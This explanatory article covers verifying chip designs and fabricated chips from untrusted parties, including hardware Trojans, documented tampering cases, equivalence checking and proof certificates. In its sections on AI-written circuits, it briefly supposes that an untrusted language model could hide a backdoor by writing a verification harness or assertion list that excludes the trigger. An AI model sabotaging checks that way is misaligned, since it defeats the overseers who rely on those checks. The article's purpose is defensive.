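# Verifying chip designs and fabricated hardware from untrusted designers and factories

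## What has to be checked between a specification and a working chip?

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a piece of silicon that carries transistors, which act as tiny electrical switches, and the metal wires that join them. A simple chip has a few thousand transistors and a modern processor has billions. Almost no organisation makes a chip alone. A company writes the design, buys parts of it ready-made, runs it through software from other firms, sends the result to a factory that is often on another continent, and gets the finished chips back through shippers and distributors. Any of these parties could change what the chip does, by mistake or on purpose, and so could the software they use. Hardware verification tries to find such changes. It is hardest when the verifiers cannot trust whoever designed or made the chip.

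### From specification to circuit board

Suppose a company wants a lock for a device's test port. The lock stores a secret 128-bit code, reads a code from the user, and opens if the two are equal. That sentence, with some details about timing and voltages, is the specification. Its weakness is in what it omits. For example, it doesn't cover how the factory should test the lock, so an engineer might add another way in for testing and consider it part of the job.

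A designer then writes the circuit as RTL (register-transfer level), which is code, usually in Verilog, that describes the circuit's registers and the logic between them. A register is a cell that holds one bit from one tick of the chip's clock to the next. The lock needs a few dozen lines, and a dishonest designer or an AI system writing the code could add one more. In a real project, much of the RTL comes from outside suppliers as ready-made blocks, such as a processor core or a test port. Some suppliers encrypt their blocks so that the buyer can simulate them but not read them. *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (Skorobogatov and Woods, 2012) lists both suppliers' blocks and insiders at the design company as possible sources of hidden functions.

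A synthesis tool, a kind of compiler for circuits, translates the RTL into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the connections between them. It picks the gates from a library of standard cells, which are ready-made drawings of single gates and registers for a given manufacturing process. With the simplest cells, the lock needs 511 of them: 256 registers for the two codes, 128 gates that each compare one pair of bits, and 127 gates that merge the 128 results into one. Engineers usually also add a scan chain, test wiring that links the registers so that the factory can load and read their contents. This wiring would expose the lock's secret code, and the risk of such leaks is one reason makers often disable scan chains after testing.

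A patient person could read through a netlist of 511 cells. The four chips that Puschner, Moos and colleagues examined in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* had between 453,850 and 1,467,851 cells each, and nobody reads a netlist of that size. The company relies on the synthesis tool. If the tool were compromised, or an intruder had access to the computer that runs it, cells could be added that no reader would come across.

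Next, place-and-route software gives every cell a position on the silicon and draws the wires. The result is the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip. The company sends it as a GDSII file to a foundry, a factory that makes chips from other companies' layouts. Wires often need more room than gates do, so the software fills the gaps between gates with filler cells that perform no logic. These are a security risk because a contractor who prepares the layout, or the software itself, could replace a filler cell with an extra gate. The customer also has to trust the standard-cell library. In some arrangements the customer works with only the outlines of the cells and the foundry inserts the full drawings, so the customer never has the complete layout.

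A mask shop, which may belong to the foundry, turns each layer of the layout into one or more masks. These are plates with patterns that are projected onto the silicon with light. The shapes on a mask legitimately differ from those in the layout, because the shop distorts them to offset the blurring of light at this scale. Someone could also tamper with the design at this stage, after the customer has finished checking the file. In *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, the hardware engineer bunnie (Andrew Huang) recalls editing masks when he worked in the chip business, and describes chips as "surprisingly malleable" even at that late stage.

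The foundry uses the masks to build many copies of the lock at once on a wafer, a disc of silicon. Its staff control the whole process, a long series of steps that deposit, etch and chemically treat one layer after another. Each copy differs slightly from the others in the width of its wires and the speed of its transistors, which engineers call process variation. The foundry or a test company then checks each copy electrically, mainly for manufacturing defects.

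A packaging company cuts up the wafer and seals each chip in a case with metal contacts. It could seal in a different chip, and the buyer might well not notice. In *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, bunnie writes that the standard way to authenticate a component is still to look at the marking on top and the finish of the case. A board assembler then solders the chip onto a circuit board beside other chips, some of which hold firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls the device. Someone can add extra parts or altered firmware at this stage. Couriers, customs officers and warehouse workers then handle the device. Someone can also buy a device, tamper with it and return it to the seller, who passes it on to the next customer. Seals do not rule out tampering, since most anti-tamper tape is sold by the roll on grey markets.

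### Trojans, triggers and golden references

A hardware Trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a circuit that makes it do something its user did not ask for. Puschner and colleagues trace the first public discussion of the threat to the US Department of Defense in 2005, and say a Trojan might, for example, act as a kill switch or leak information. Researchers usually divide a Trojan into a trigger, which is the condition that activates it, and a payload, which is what it then does.

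In the lock, a Trojan could be a few hundred extra gates that recognise one additional code, known only to the attacker. Receiving that code is the trigger, and opening the lock is the payload. The lock works correctly with every other code. There are 2^128 possible codes, about 3.4 × 10^38, so a tester trying a billion per second would need about 10^22 years to try them all. Skorobogatov and Woods raise the same difficulty for complex circuits in general. They add that tests that compare a chip's responses with the expected ones will miss a Trojan that only leaks information, because it never takes control of anything.

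Intent distinguishes a Trojan from a bug, but nobody can see intent in silicon. The term "backdoor" makes the distinction less clear, because it covers any hidden way around a device's normal access controls, whether an attacker added it or the maker built it for testing and didn't tell the customer.

To find a change, the checker needs a golden reference to compare with, meaning a design or chip that the checker takes to be correct. Puschner and colleagues assumed a malicious factory or shipper and treated every other step as free of Trojans, which let them use the layout file as their reference. That was reasonable for their question, but a comparison can be no more reliable than its reference. If the designer had written a Trojan into the RTL, the layout would contain it too, and a chip with the Trojan would match the layout.

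A golden chip must itself be shown to be clean. The most thorough way to check a chip is to take it apart, but Skorobogatov and Woods point out that this fails when only a small fraction of the chips carry the Trojan, because the samples examined may all be clean.

### Why comparing chips is harder than comparing files

Until the foundry makes the masks, the design exists only as files, and copies of a file are easy to compare. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of symbols, called a hash, and changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different hash. If two people get the same hash from their copies, they can be practically certain that the copies are identical. bunnie argues that this is why people can reasonably trust open-source software with tens of millions of lines of code. Experts review the program, and each user's computer can confirm, just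 before running it, that it has the version they reviewed.

Chips can't be checked the way software can, because a chip is not a string of symbols and someone has to measure it first. Measuring modern transistors is slow and usually destroys the chip. For a full check, bunnie's options are to strip the chip layer by layer and photograph it in a scanning electron microscope (SEM), or to image it with X-rays at a facility the size of a building. The SEM method destroys the chip it checks, so the customer's device contains a different one. Even if a chip survives inspection, someone could swap it on its way to the user, whereas software can be checked a fraction of a second before it is used.

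Process variation makes chips even harder to check, because chips made from the same design differ slightly even when nobody has tampered with them, unlike copies of a file. Any comparison between chips therefore needs a tolerance, and a small enough malicious change will fit within it. Comparing files is not entirely safe either, because a chip computes the hash, and a malicious chip could report that a bad file matches a good one.

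### Three separate questions

The lock could have gained the extra code at almost any stage, and the stage determines which check would find it, so it helps to separate three questions.

Checking whether the design does what the company wanted means comparing the RTL with an intention that exists only in prose and in people's heads, so there is no golden reference. Engineers simulate the RTL, search it for logic that seems to serve no purpose, or write down properties the circuit must have and try to prove them. For the lock, one property is that it opens only if the two codes are equal. Trying to prove this would expose the extra code. But somebody has to think of stating the property, and for a large design the list of things it must never do is very long.

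The layout has to be checked against the design. The RTL, netlist and layout are all files, but they describe the circuit in different forms, so their hashes differ even when nothing is wrong. Engineers instead use equivalence checking, which proves mathematically that two circuit descriptions give the same outputs for every possible input. For the lock, this covers all 2^128 codes without trying each one. Other software recovers a netlist from the finished layout and compares it with the intended one. If the synthesis tool added the extra code, these checks should find it, provided the checking software is sound and whoever corrupted the synthesis tool did not also corrupt the checker.

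Checking that the chip matches the layout requires physical evidence, either electrical measurements or images of the silicon. If the foundry added the extra code, it won't appear in the RTL, the netlist or the layout, so further analysis of those files can't reveal it.

A chip that passes all three checks can still sit on a board next to a part that should not be there, or run firmware that someone has altered. Two of the four cases below involve problems of this kind.

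### The public record

Four real or alleged cases come up often in discussions of hardware tampering. The evidence for them varies widely, and none shows a foundry altering a chip without its customer's knowledge.

The best-documented case is the interception of shipments by the US National Security Agency (NSA). The head of one of its departments described the practice for colleagues in an internal newsletter, NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010). Agency staff diverted servers and routers on their way to customers, installed "beacon implants" at a secret location, repackaged the devices and sent them on. Some were bound for the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment. After several months, a beacon there contacted the agency, which then collected call records from the Syrian mobile network. The newsletter became public in May 2014 with Glenn Greenwald's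 book *No Place to Hide*, along with a photograph of staff working on a Cisco router, as described in Engadget's *Latest Snowden leak reveals the NSA intercepted and bugged Cisco routers* (2014). Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama, and the company began shipping equipment to fake addresses, according to the security writer Bruce Schneier's *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (2015). An operator's own account, written for colleagues and illustrated with photographs, is about as strong as evidence of such a practice gets. However, it concerns finished devices in transit, and the department head did not specify whether a beacon was an added part or altered firmware.

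The evidence is much weaker for the story that Bloomberg Businessweek published in October 2018. It said that Chinese agents had fitted spy chips the size of a grain onto server boards from the US company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it, and US officials disputed it. In February 2021 Bloomberg published a follow-up citing 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials, who described years of federal scrutiny of Supermicro's products. It also quoted an executive, Mike Quinn, who said that Air Force officials had briefed him about added chips. The follow-up led a prominent sceptic, Schneier (2021), to write in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* that he seemed to have been wrong to disbelieve the first story. Hackett (2021) was not persuaded, and noted in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*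 that the new article relied heavily on anonymous or second-hand sources and did not try to support the earlier claims about Apple and Amazon, although Bloomberg never retracted them.

Supermicro (2021) replied that an outside security firm had examined its products and found no malicious chips, and that the NSA could not confirm the events in the new article. Supermicro is not neutral, but the strongest objection seems to be the one Schneier himself made in 2018. If someone had put such chips on large numbers of boards, a photograph of one should have surfaced, and by February 2021 none had. A small, targeted batch would have left fewer traces, but Bloomberg originally made a different claim.

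The physical finding in the ProASIC3 case is fairly solid, and the dispute is about what to call it. The ProASIC3 is an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a chip whose logic the customer configures after manufacture. Its maker, Actel, later part of Microsemi, sold it as highly secure, and it went into military and industrial equipment. Skorobogatov and Woods reported an undocumented function in the silicon, protected by its own 128-bit key, which they extracted. A person with the key and the chip could reprogram protected memory and read out the customer's design, although Actel had claimed there was no way to read it back. Skorobogatov and Woods later added that the same key worked in every ProASIC3 and in three related product families. They called the function a deliberate backdoor.

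Microsemi answered that this was an internal test facility, which it disabled in all shipped devices and which nobody could enter without the customer's own passcode. The company also said that it could not confirm or deny the findings without more technical detail, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Chip Maker Comments on Backdoor Found on Chip*. Much of the press had meanwhile reported the paper as a story about Chinese sabotage, which the paper did not allege. A researcher quoted by Schneier (2012), in *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*, thought it highly improbable that a factory had added anything so complex, and bet that the company knew of the function and regarded it as a debugging feature. This is the best-supported explanation. Skorobogatov, in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, reports that Microsemi reviewed the findings with him and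 confirmed that the mechanism is the factory test interface. He had some interest in the publicity, since his co-author's company owned and licensed the technique. But if he relates Microsemi's confirmation accurately, there is little doubt that the access existed. The company's motive makes little practical difference to a customer who had relied on the claim that nobody could read the design back.

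The most recent case has the least public evidence. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the US chip company Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, an AI chip Nvidia had developed for the Chinese market. The regulator's statement, as reported in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), cited unnamed American experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and shut down remotely. iTnews' *Nvidia says its chips have no 'backdoors'* reported that the regulator did not elaborate on the risks, and linked the summons to proposals in Washington to require location verification in exported chips. Nvidia denied the accusation at once, and again at greater length in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Outsiders have almost no evidence for judging the accusation, because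 it came without technical detail and the denial came from the accused company.

Nvidia has since openly built a location feature. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes it as optional software that customers install, and that estimates a chip's position from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. It was still unreleased in the second half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. This software is not evidence that the H20 has a hidden function. The regulator had asked Nvidia for supporting documents, but documents can only describe the design as Nvidia presents it. Someone would still have to examine the chips to learn whether they contain anything more.

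## How can two descriptions of a circuit be proved to behave alike?

Equivalence checking lets a customer accept a netlist without trusting the synthesis tool that produced it. The checking software either proves that the netlist matches the RTL or produces an input for which they differ. Because it only compares the two, it won't find a Trojan that is already in the RTL.

### Joining two circuits into one

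The simplest case is combinational logic, which has no registers, so its outputs depend only on the present inputs. Take a circuit with three one-bit inputs and the output f = ab + (not a)c, where ab means "a AND b" and + means OR. This circuit is a selector that outputs b if a is 1 and c if a is 0. Suppose a synthesis tool adds a term, giving g = f + bc. Engineers sometimes add such a term to stop the output from flickering when a changes. The customer wants to know whether the extra term also changes the function.

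To compare the two circuits, the checker connects both to the same three inputs and feeds their outputs into an XOR gate, which outputs 1 only if its inputs differ. Engineers call the combined circuit a miter. If the circuits have many outputs, each pair of corresponding outputs gets its own XOR gate, and an OR gate merges the results. The two circuits are equivalent if no input makes the miter output 1.

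With three inputs, all eight combinations are easy to try. The last column shows a tampered version of g with an added term, a(not b)c.

| a | b | c | f | g | tampered g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

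The columns for f and g agree in every row, so the extra term bc does not change the output. The tampered version differs from f at a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, so that input is the counterexample.

The table doubles in length with every additional input, so checkers instead use a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. The checker translates each gate into clauses, which are lists of conditions, at least one of which must hold. If d stands for bc, the OR gate that computes g from f and d becomes three clauses: "g or not f", "g or not d", and "f or d or not g". The requirement that f and g differ adds "f or g" and "not f or not g". Any values that satisfy all the clauses include an input for which the circuits give different outputs. If no such values exist, the circuits are equivalent.

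A solver guesses a value and follows its consequences. If it guesses that f is 1, then g must be 0, because the two have to differ. But the OR gate makes g 1 whenever f is 1, so f must be 0 and g must be 1. This requires bc to be 1, so b and c are both 1. Since f is 0, ab and (not a)c must both be 0. With b and c at 1, the first requires a to be 0 and the second requires a to be 1. No input satisfies both conditions, so the solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, which proves the circuits equivalent without going through the eight rows.

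For the tampered g, the solver again finds that f must be 0. This time the extra term a(not b)c can make g equal 1, which requires a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1. These values satisfy every clause, so the solver returns them.

### Finding one input value out of 2^64

Suppose the circuit has a 64-bit input and someone has altered it to give a wrong output for exactly one value. Testing would almost certainly miss this, as it would miss the extra code in the lock, but the solver can work backwards from the difference in outputs. The outputs differ only if the added comparator outputs 1. The comparator joins 64 one-bit comparisons with AND gates, and an AND gate outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. The solver can therefore deduce the input bits one at a time, and after 64 steps it has the value. It would find the attacker's extra 128-bit code in the lock in the same way.

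This works because a solver can easily work backwards from a comparator's output to its input. Cryptographic hash functions are designed to resist this, so a solver would probably run out of time on a trigger built from one. It would then return "unknown", which a customer should never count as a pass. If an ordinary block of logic suddenly becomes very hard to verify, somebody should investigate.

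### Decision diagrams and internal matches

In the 1990s, checkers relied heavily on binary decision diagrams (BDDs). A BDD is a flowchart that tests the inputs in a fixed order and ends at 0 or 1, with all duplicate parts merged and all pointless tests removed. In 1986 the computer scientist Randal Bryant showed that, for a given order of inputs, every function has exactly one such diagram. To compare two circuits, the checker builds both diagrams and sees whether they are identical. The diagram for f tests a, then tests b if a is 1 or c if a is 0. The diagram for g is the same. The diagram for the tampered g differs only in the arrow followed when b is 0, which leads to the test of c instead of straight to 0. The size of a BDD depends heavily on the order of the inputs, and for some functions every order gives an enormous diagram.

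Modern checkers break a large miter into smaller proofs. Synthesis usually leaves many internal wires that carry the same function in both circuits, and the checker can prove those equal first. *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The checker simulates both circuits on a sample of inputs and groups the wires whose values always agreed. This agreement only suggests equivalence, so the checker works from the inputs towards the outputs, checking each pair with a SAT solver or a BDD. It merges the wires it proves equal, which makes later proofs smaller. *ReVEAL* (2025) calls the version with a SAT solver "SAT sweeping". The procedure also helps with security, because wires that fail to match tend to lie near or downstream of a change and so help an engineer locate it.

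### Circuits with registers

Chips have registers, so their outputs depend on earlier inputs as well as present ones. After ordinary synthesis, each register in the netlist still corresponds to one in the RTL. The checker pairs them up, mostly by name, and cuts both circuits at the registers. It treats each register's current value as an extra input that can be anything, and its next value as an extra output to compare. This leaves a set of combinational problems, one for each "logic cone", the logic that feeds a single register or output. If the paired registers start equal and each pair of cones computes the same value, the two circuits always produce the same outputs.

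This also catches Trojans that activate after a delay. For example, a Trojan might count to a trillion before it acts. Its counter has no matching register in the RTL, so the checker lets the counter take any value, including a trillion, and finds the difference immediately.

The method can raise false alarms, because it also considers register values that never occur. For example, a controller with three states might store them in three registers, exactly one of which is 1 at any time. If the synthesis tool has used this fact to simplify the logic, the simplified logic may behave differently from the RTL when two registers are 1, although this never happens. The checker must then consider only states that the circuit can reach after a reset. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) describes a system that by default lets registers take any value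 when it compares cones, and falls back on such a sequential check where necessary.

One way to check sequentially is bounded search. The checker connects, say, 30 copies of the miter in a row. Each copy represents one clock tick and takes its register values from the copy before it. A SAT solver then looks for a sequence of inputs that produces a difference within 30 ticks of a reset. Any difference it finds is real, but the search doesn't cover later ticks, so it would miss the counting Trojan.

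Induction can remove the limit. The checker first shows by bounded search that the circuits agree for the first k ticks. It then assumes that they have agreed for k ticks in a row, starting from any state, and checks whether they could differ on the next tick. If they can't, they agree forever. The counting Trojan would make this second step fail, because the starting state could be one in which the counter has almost finished. A failure doesn't prove that there is a Trojan, though, since the circuit may never reach that starting state. An engineer then has to increase k or prove another fact that rules that state out. Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues (2025), in *NotSoTiny*, built a check of this kind with Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool, and set k to 30. They describe the guarantee as bounded and warn that it could miss bugs that appear only after longer sequences.

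Retiming makes the sequential problem hard to avoid. This optimisation moves registers across gates to shorten the slowest path through a circuit. For example, a circuit might store two bits and AND them on the next tick, while the retimed version might AND them first and store only the result. Given suitable starting values, both circuits produce the same outputs, but the checker cannot pair their registers because the original has two and the retimed version has one.

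### How hard is it in general?

Finding an input that distinguishes two combinational circuits is NP-complete, which means that a proposed input is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Showing that no distinguishing input exists is co-NP-complete. Bounded search over k ticks is the same kind of problem on a circuit k times as large. Sequential equivalence without a bound is PSPACE-complete, which researchers believe is harder still. A circuit with n registers can have 2^n states, and the shortest input sequence that reveals a difference may be exponentially long.

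These results concern the worst case. In practice, very large designs can be compared because a netlist normally resembles the RTL it came from.

Multipliers are a well-known exception. A circuit that multiplies two n-bit numbers typically forms n² one-bit products, which it can add in many different orders. Two correct multipliers may therefore share few intermediate sums, leaving the checker with few internal matches. BDDs don't help either. Bryant proved in 1991 that the diagram for a multiplier's middle output bit grows exponentially with n, whatever the order of the inputs.

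Algebra often works better. *RTLREX* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains it with a half adder, the circuit that adds two bits, a and b. It outputs a sum bit s, which is a XOR b, and a carry bit t, which is a AND b. Treating the bits as ordinary numbers gives s = a + b − 2ab and t = ab. The carry counts double, so the value of the output is s + 2t = (a + b − 2ab) + 2ab = a + b. Software can apply such identities throughout a multiplier and check that the difference between the two circuits reduces to zero, but the intermediate formulas can become huge. Tang and colleagues normally stopped at 100,000 terms, and raised the limit to a million for one circuit.

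Their largest circuit, which had 91,584 gates and 830 input bits and computed a sum of 13 products, needed two kinds of proof. The system constructed an intermediate circuit that kept most of the original's gates but rebuilt the final addition in a regular form. The two circuits were so similar that conventional equivalence checking could prove they matched, and algebra could prove that the intermediate circuit matched the short arithmetic formula. *ReVEAL* instead uses machine learning to guess which standard architecture a multiplier follows, picks a pre-verified template with that architecture, and uses a SAT solver to compare it with the multiplier. A wrong guess can waste time but can't produce a false proof, because the solver still has to prove the match.

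### Equivalence checking in industry

Chip companies routinely run equivalence checks with commercial tools such as Synopsys's Formality and Cadence's Conformal. They compare the RTL with the netlist after synthesis, then check again after scan-chain insertion and after place-and-route, which resizes gates and adds buffers. The check is especially useful for late edits. If a bug turns up shortly before the company sends the layout to the foundry, an engineer changes a few gates in the netlist by hand, because repeating synthesis would disrupt the nearly finished layout. The engineer also corrects the RTL. The equivalence check then confirms that the netlist edit has the same effect as the RTL correction and no other, even if an outside contractor made the edit.

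Such a proof holds only under the settings the engineers chose. A scan chain adds behaviour that the RTL doesn't describe, so engineers usually tell the checker to assume that test mode is off. The proof then doesn't cover test mode, which somebody has to check separately. The proof also covers only logical behaviour, so it can still succeed when extra gates leak a key through the chip's power consumption without affecting any output. Checkers commonly list the registers they couldn't match, and a security reviewer should read that list.

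Testing can miss faults that affect very few inputs, as it did with the best-known hardware bug. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong. For example, it gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374, when the correct answer is about 1.33382. The processor chose each digit of a quotient from a lookup table, and five entries that should have contained 2 contained 0. Intel estimated that the fault would affect one in nine billion random divisions, which explains why testing had missed it. Replacing the chips cost the company 475 million dollars.

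Comparing the RTL with the netlist would not have revealed the bug if both contained the faulty table. Catching it by proof required comparing the design with the mathematical definition of division, and the industry became willing to pay for such proofs because the bug had been so expensive. Intel's competitor AMD commissioned a machine-checked proof of the division program in its K5 processor. In 2009 Roope Kaivola and colleagues at Intel reported that formal verification had become the main way to check the part of the Core i7 that does calculations, replacing much of the testing there. Companies also compare RTL directly with a C or C++ program that defines the intended arithmetic. *FormalRTL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) names Synopsys's HECTOR and Cadence's Jasper C Apps as commercial tools for this.

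### Who checks the checker?

An equivalence checker is itself a large program, and its users must trust it more when it reports that two circuits are equivalent than when it reports a difference. Anyone can check a reported difference by simulating both circuits on the counterexample, but there is no comparable test for a report of equivalence.

A proof certificate fills this gap. While the solver works, it writes down every clause it derives, ending with the "empty clause", which stands for a contradiction. A separate program, the proof checker, then confirms that each clause follows from the earlier ones. For f and g, the certificate needs only two lines. The first is "not f", which the checker confirms by assuming that f is 1 and finding that g would have to be both 0 and 1. The second is the empty clause. With f at 0, the existing clauses force b and c to 1 and then require a to be both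 0 and 1. The checker never has to try different values in search of a solution, so it can be far simpler than the solver.

Certificates can be enormous. One for a mathematical problem in 2016 took up 200 terabytes. But the program that checks them can be small enough for people to verify. Yong Kiam Tan, Marijn Heule and Magnus Myreen proved one such checker, cake_lpr, correct down to its machine code. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes solvers tailored to particular kinds of problem, including circuit equivalence. Certificates are particularly useful for these solvers because nobody has years of experience with them. Some of the paper's equivalence solvers log their steps in DRAT, a common certificate format, and return "unknown" for cases they can't handle.

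However, a certificate covers only the clauses, which a program has to translate from the Verilog. If that program dropped the attacker's extra gate, the certificate would still be valid, but it would apply to a circuit without that gate instead of the one the customer cares about.

Another safeguard is to recheck results with a different tool. Efe and colleagues took 152 results that their main checker had accepted and tried to prove them again with two other methods. They confirmed 147, and the attempts on the other five ran out of time. This is good evidence against errors in the main checker's proof search, but weaker evidence against errors in reading the circuits, because much of the software behind both the main checker and the other methods builds on Yosys.

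If a solver times out, it remains unknown whether the two descriptions are equivalent. Tang and colleagues point out that the published version of WolFEx, an earlier tool that recovers arithmetic from netlists, returns "true" if it finds no counterexample within the time limit. Their own system treats both timeouts and contradictions between two solvers as "unknown". A failed proof isn't evidence of a difference either. When Ghorab and colleagues compared each of 3,062 reference designs with itself, their script proved only 1,114 equivalent, because it was general and hadn't been adapted to individual designs.

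The errors discussed so far are honest mistakes, but someone could also compromise the design software deliberately. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that would insert a backdoor into a login program, and would also insert the code for doing so into any new version of the compiler. The source code of both programs would look clean. In 2015 altered copies of Apple's development tool Xcode added malicious code to apps without their developers' knowledge. A compromised synthesis tool could similarly add malicious circuitry to a chip design, though there seems to be no public case of this with a commercial tool.

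An equivalence check should expose such a tool unless the attacker also controls the checker. Synopsys and Cadence each sell both kinds of software, and a customer may well run both on the same computers. A compromised checker could falsely report that the circuits are equivalent. The customer can instead use a checker from a different supplier on a separate machine, or require a certificate and check it independently, though commercial tools rarely seem to offer one. The customer should also record the hash of the netlist that passed and confirm that the file sent to place-and-route has the same hash.

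### Circuits that language models propose

Equivalence checkers also let engineers use RTL from a language model without trusting the model. Tests alone are a poor substitute. Ghorab and colleagues took designs from Tiny Tapeout, a programme that puts many people's small circuits on a shared chip, removed one module from each, and had language models rewrite it. For the three models whose test results they examined, code that compiled passed the designs' own tests 95 to 97% of the time. But even the best of the 11 models they evaluated produced a provably equivalent module in only about 23% of tasks. Half of the tests exercised no more than about 67% of the design, and the typical test checked the results only once. The models are now outdated, and the 23% excludes any correct modules that the script couldn't prove equivalent, so the figure is better evidence about the tests than about what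 models can do today.

In FormalRTL, Li and colleagues made the checker part of the design process. Their system splits a C program into functions and has two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, write a hardware module for each. An academic tool, hw-cbmc, compares the module with the C function. If they differ, a model receives the counterexample and tries to correct the code, up to 20 times. The test designs were arithmetic units for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, and the largest had about 1,130 lines of RTL. Depending on the module, between 5 and 95% of first attempts passed, and between 70 and 100% passed in the end. For one module, 95% passed in the end when the model received counterexamples, compared with 55% when it didn't. Li and colleagues do not report how long the proofs took.

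In FormalRTL, the model also writes the harness, the code that defines which inputs the checker considers and which outputs it compares. An untrusted model could therefore write a harness that excludes the inputs that trigger a backdoor in its circuit. It would be safer for people, or software they trust, to write the harness and for the model to write only the circuit.

Efe and colleagues applied the same principle in the opposite direction with LOCA, a system that turns netlists back into readable RTL. LOCA divides a netlist into logic cones for groups of related registers and gives each to a separate language-model agent to rewrite. A formal tool then proves the rewrite equivalent or returns a counterexample. If the agent still fails after two more tries, LOCA keeps the original gates, so a wrong rewrite never enters the result. LOCA succeeded at least once in 17 of 21 combinations of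 model and design, compared with 6 when the model received the whole netlist at once. Success required both a proof of equivalence and the removal of more than 60% of the basic logic operators, because a copy of the gates would also pass the proof. The two final proofs together took a median of 2 seconds and a maximum of 251. The largest netlist that the final version converted successfully had 4,909 gates, though an earlier version converted one with 20,794.

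Efe and colleagues present LOCA as an attack because readable RTL would help a foundry insert a Trojan. A customer could also use LOCA to understand a netlist from a supplier.

Tang and colleagues recovered and proved all 30 of their netlists, which ranged from 35 to 91,584 gates and contained no registers. Their standard procedure, with limits of a minute or two for each tool, was enough for 18. The other 12 needed additional proof methods with limits set individually, so the process was less automatic for difficult arithmetic. Even the largest of these circuits is much smaller than the chips that Puschner and colleagues examined. Companies do compare designs of that size, but normally the two descriptions share much of their structure, an advantage that is lost when a model completely reorganises the circuit.

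In *CKTFORMALIZER*, Xiong, Han and colleagues (2026) had a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write circuits in Lean and try to prove that they matched a specification. Lean is a language for both definitions and proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning. On 30 benchmark problems, the model completed 16 proofs when it had to write everything in a single attempt, and 19 when it could see after each step what remained to be proved. The proofs apply to the circuit in Lean, which other software then translates into SystemVerilog, an extension of Verilog. Nobody has proved that this translation is correct, so Xiong and colleagues test its output separately.

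In the single-attempt version, the model also wrote the specification, so a model could prove a statement that is true but weaker than the customer needs. Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* that, across the field, a proof can pass the tool's checks without capturing what the designer intended. The customer therefore has to read the statement being proved, even though the kernel can check the proof.

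## How can a design be searched for hidden functions when no reference is trusted?

If the lock's RTL already accepts an attacker's second code, equivalence checking won't reveal it. Somebody has to find that code by studying the RTL without a correct design to compare it with.

### What a specification leaves open

A specification usually lists what a circuit must do and seldom rules out everything else. *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* (Tan, Meng and Lyu, 2026) gives the example of a divider that takes a 16-bit dividend and an 8-bit divisor. The dividend must equal quotient × divisor + remainder, and the remainder must be smaller than the divisor. This rule fixes both outputs unless the divisor is zero, as it is in 65,536 of the 2^24 possible input combinations. In those cases the circuit could output anything, even part of a secret key from elsewhere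 on the chip, without breaking the rule.

Engineers call the cases where a design's behaviour is unspecified "don't cares", and synthesis tools legitimately use them to save gates. *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions* (2021) deals with Trojans hidden in these cases.

Honest designers also fill gaps in a specification in different ways. Tan and colleagues had a language model write ten circuits from each of five specifications and observed between 4 and 9 different behaviours per specification. Adding explicit requirements, for example about timing and unusual inputs, reduced this to between 1 and 3. Unexpected behaviour is therefore weak evidence of malice, and a customer who wants to rule out a behaviour has to say so in the specification.

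### Proving stated properties

Engineers usually write such requirements as assertions, short formal statements about a circuit's signals. One assertion for the divider is that the remainder is less than the divisor whenever the divisor is not zero. A property checker either proves that the assertion always holds or returns a sequence of inputs that violates it. For the lock, the violating input would be the attacker's code.

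Good assertions take time to write, so Tan and colleagues had the language model that designs the circuit also write the assertions, about 18 per task. On two sets of larger designs, the formal tool accepted 86% and 91% of them. Roughly a tenth of the usable ones were vacuous, meaning they tested nothing because their "if" condition never occurred in any run. Even so, for parts of the OR1200, an open-source processor, the share of correct circuits rose from 12% to 40% when the model received the assertions and one round of counterexamples.

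Those mistakes were unintentional, but an untrusted model could deliberately leave out the assertion that its Trojan would violate. A person would have to review the list of assertions, and Zheng and colleagues point out that no single coverage measure can show that verification is finished.

### Comparing a design with itself

For some circuits, the customer doesn't need to list what the design must not do. *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues, 2023) covers circuits whose result for one input doesn't depend on earlier inputs. An encryption circuit is a typical example, because the same key and plaintext should always give the same ciphertext. A Trojan that counts encryptions, or waits for a particular series of plaintexts, breaks this rule.

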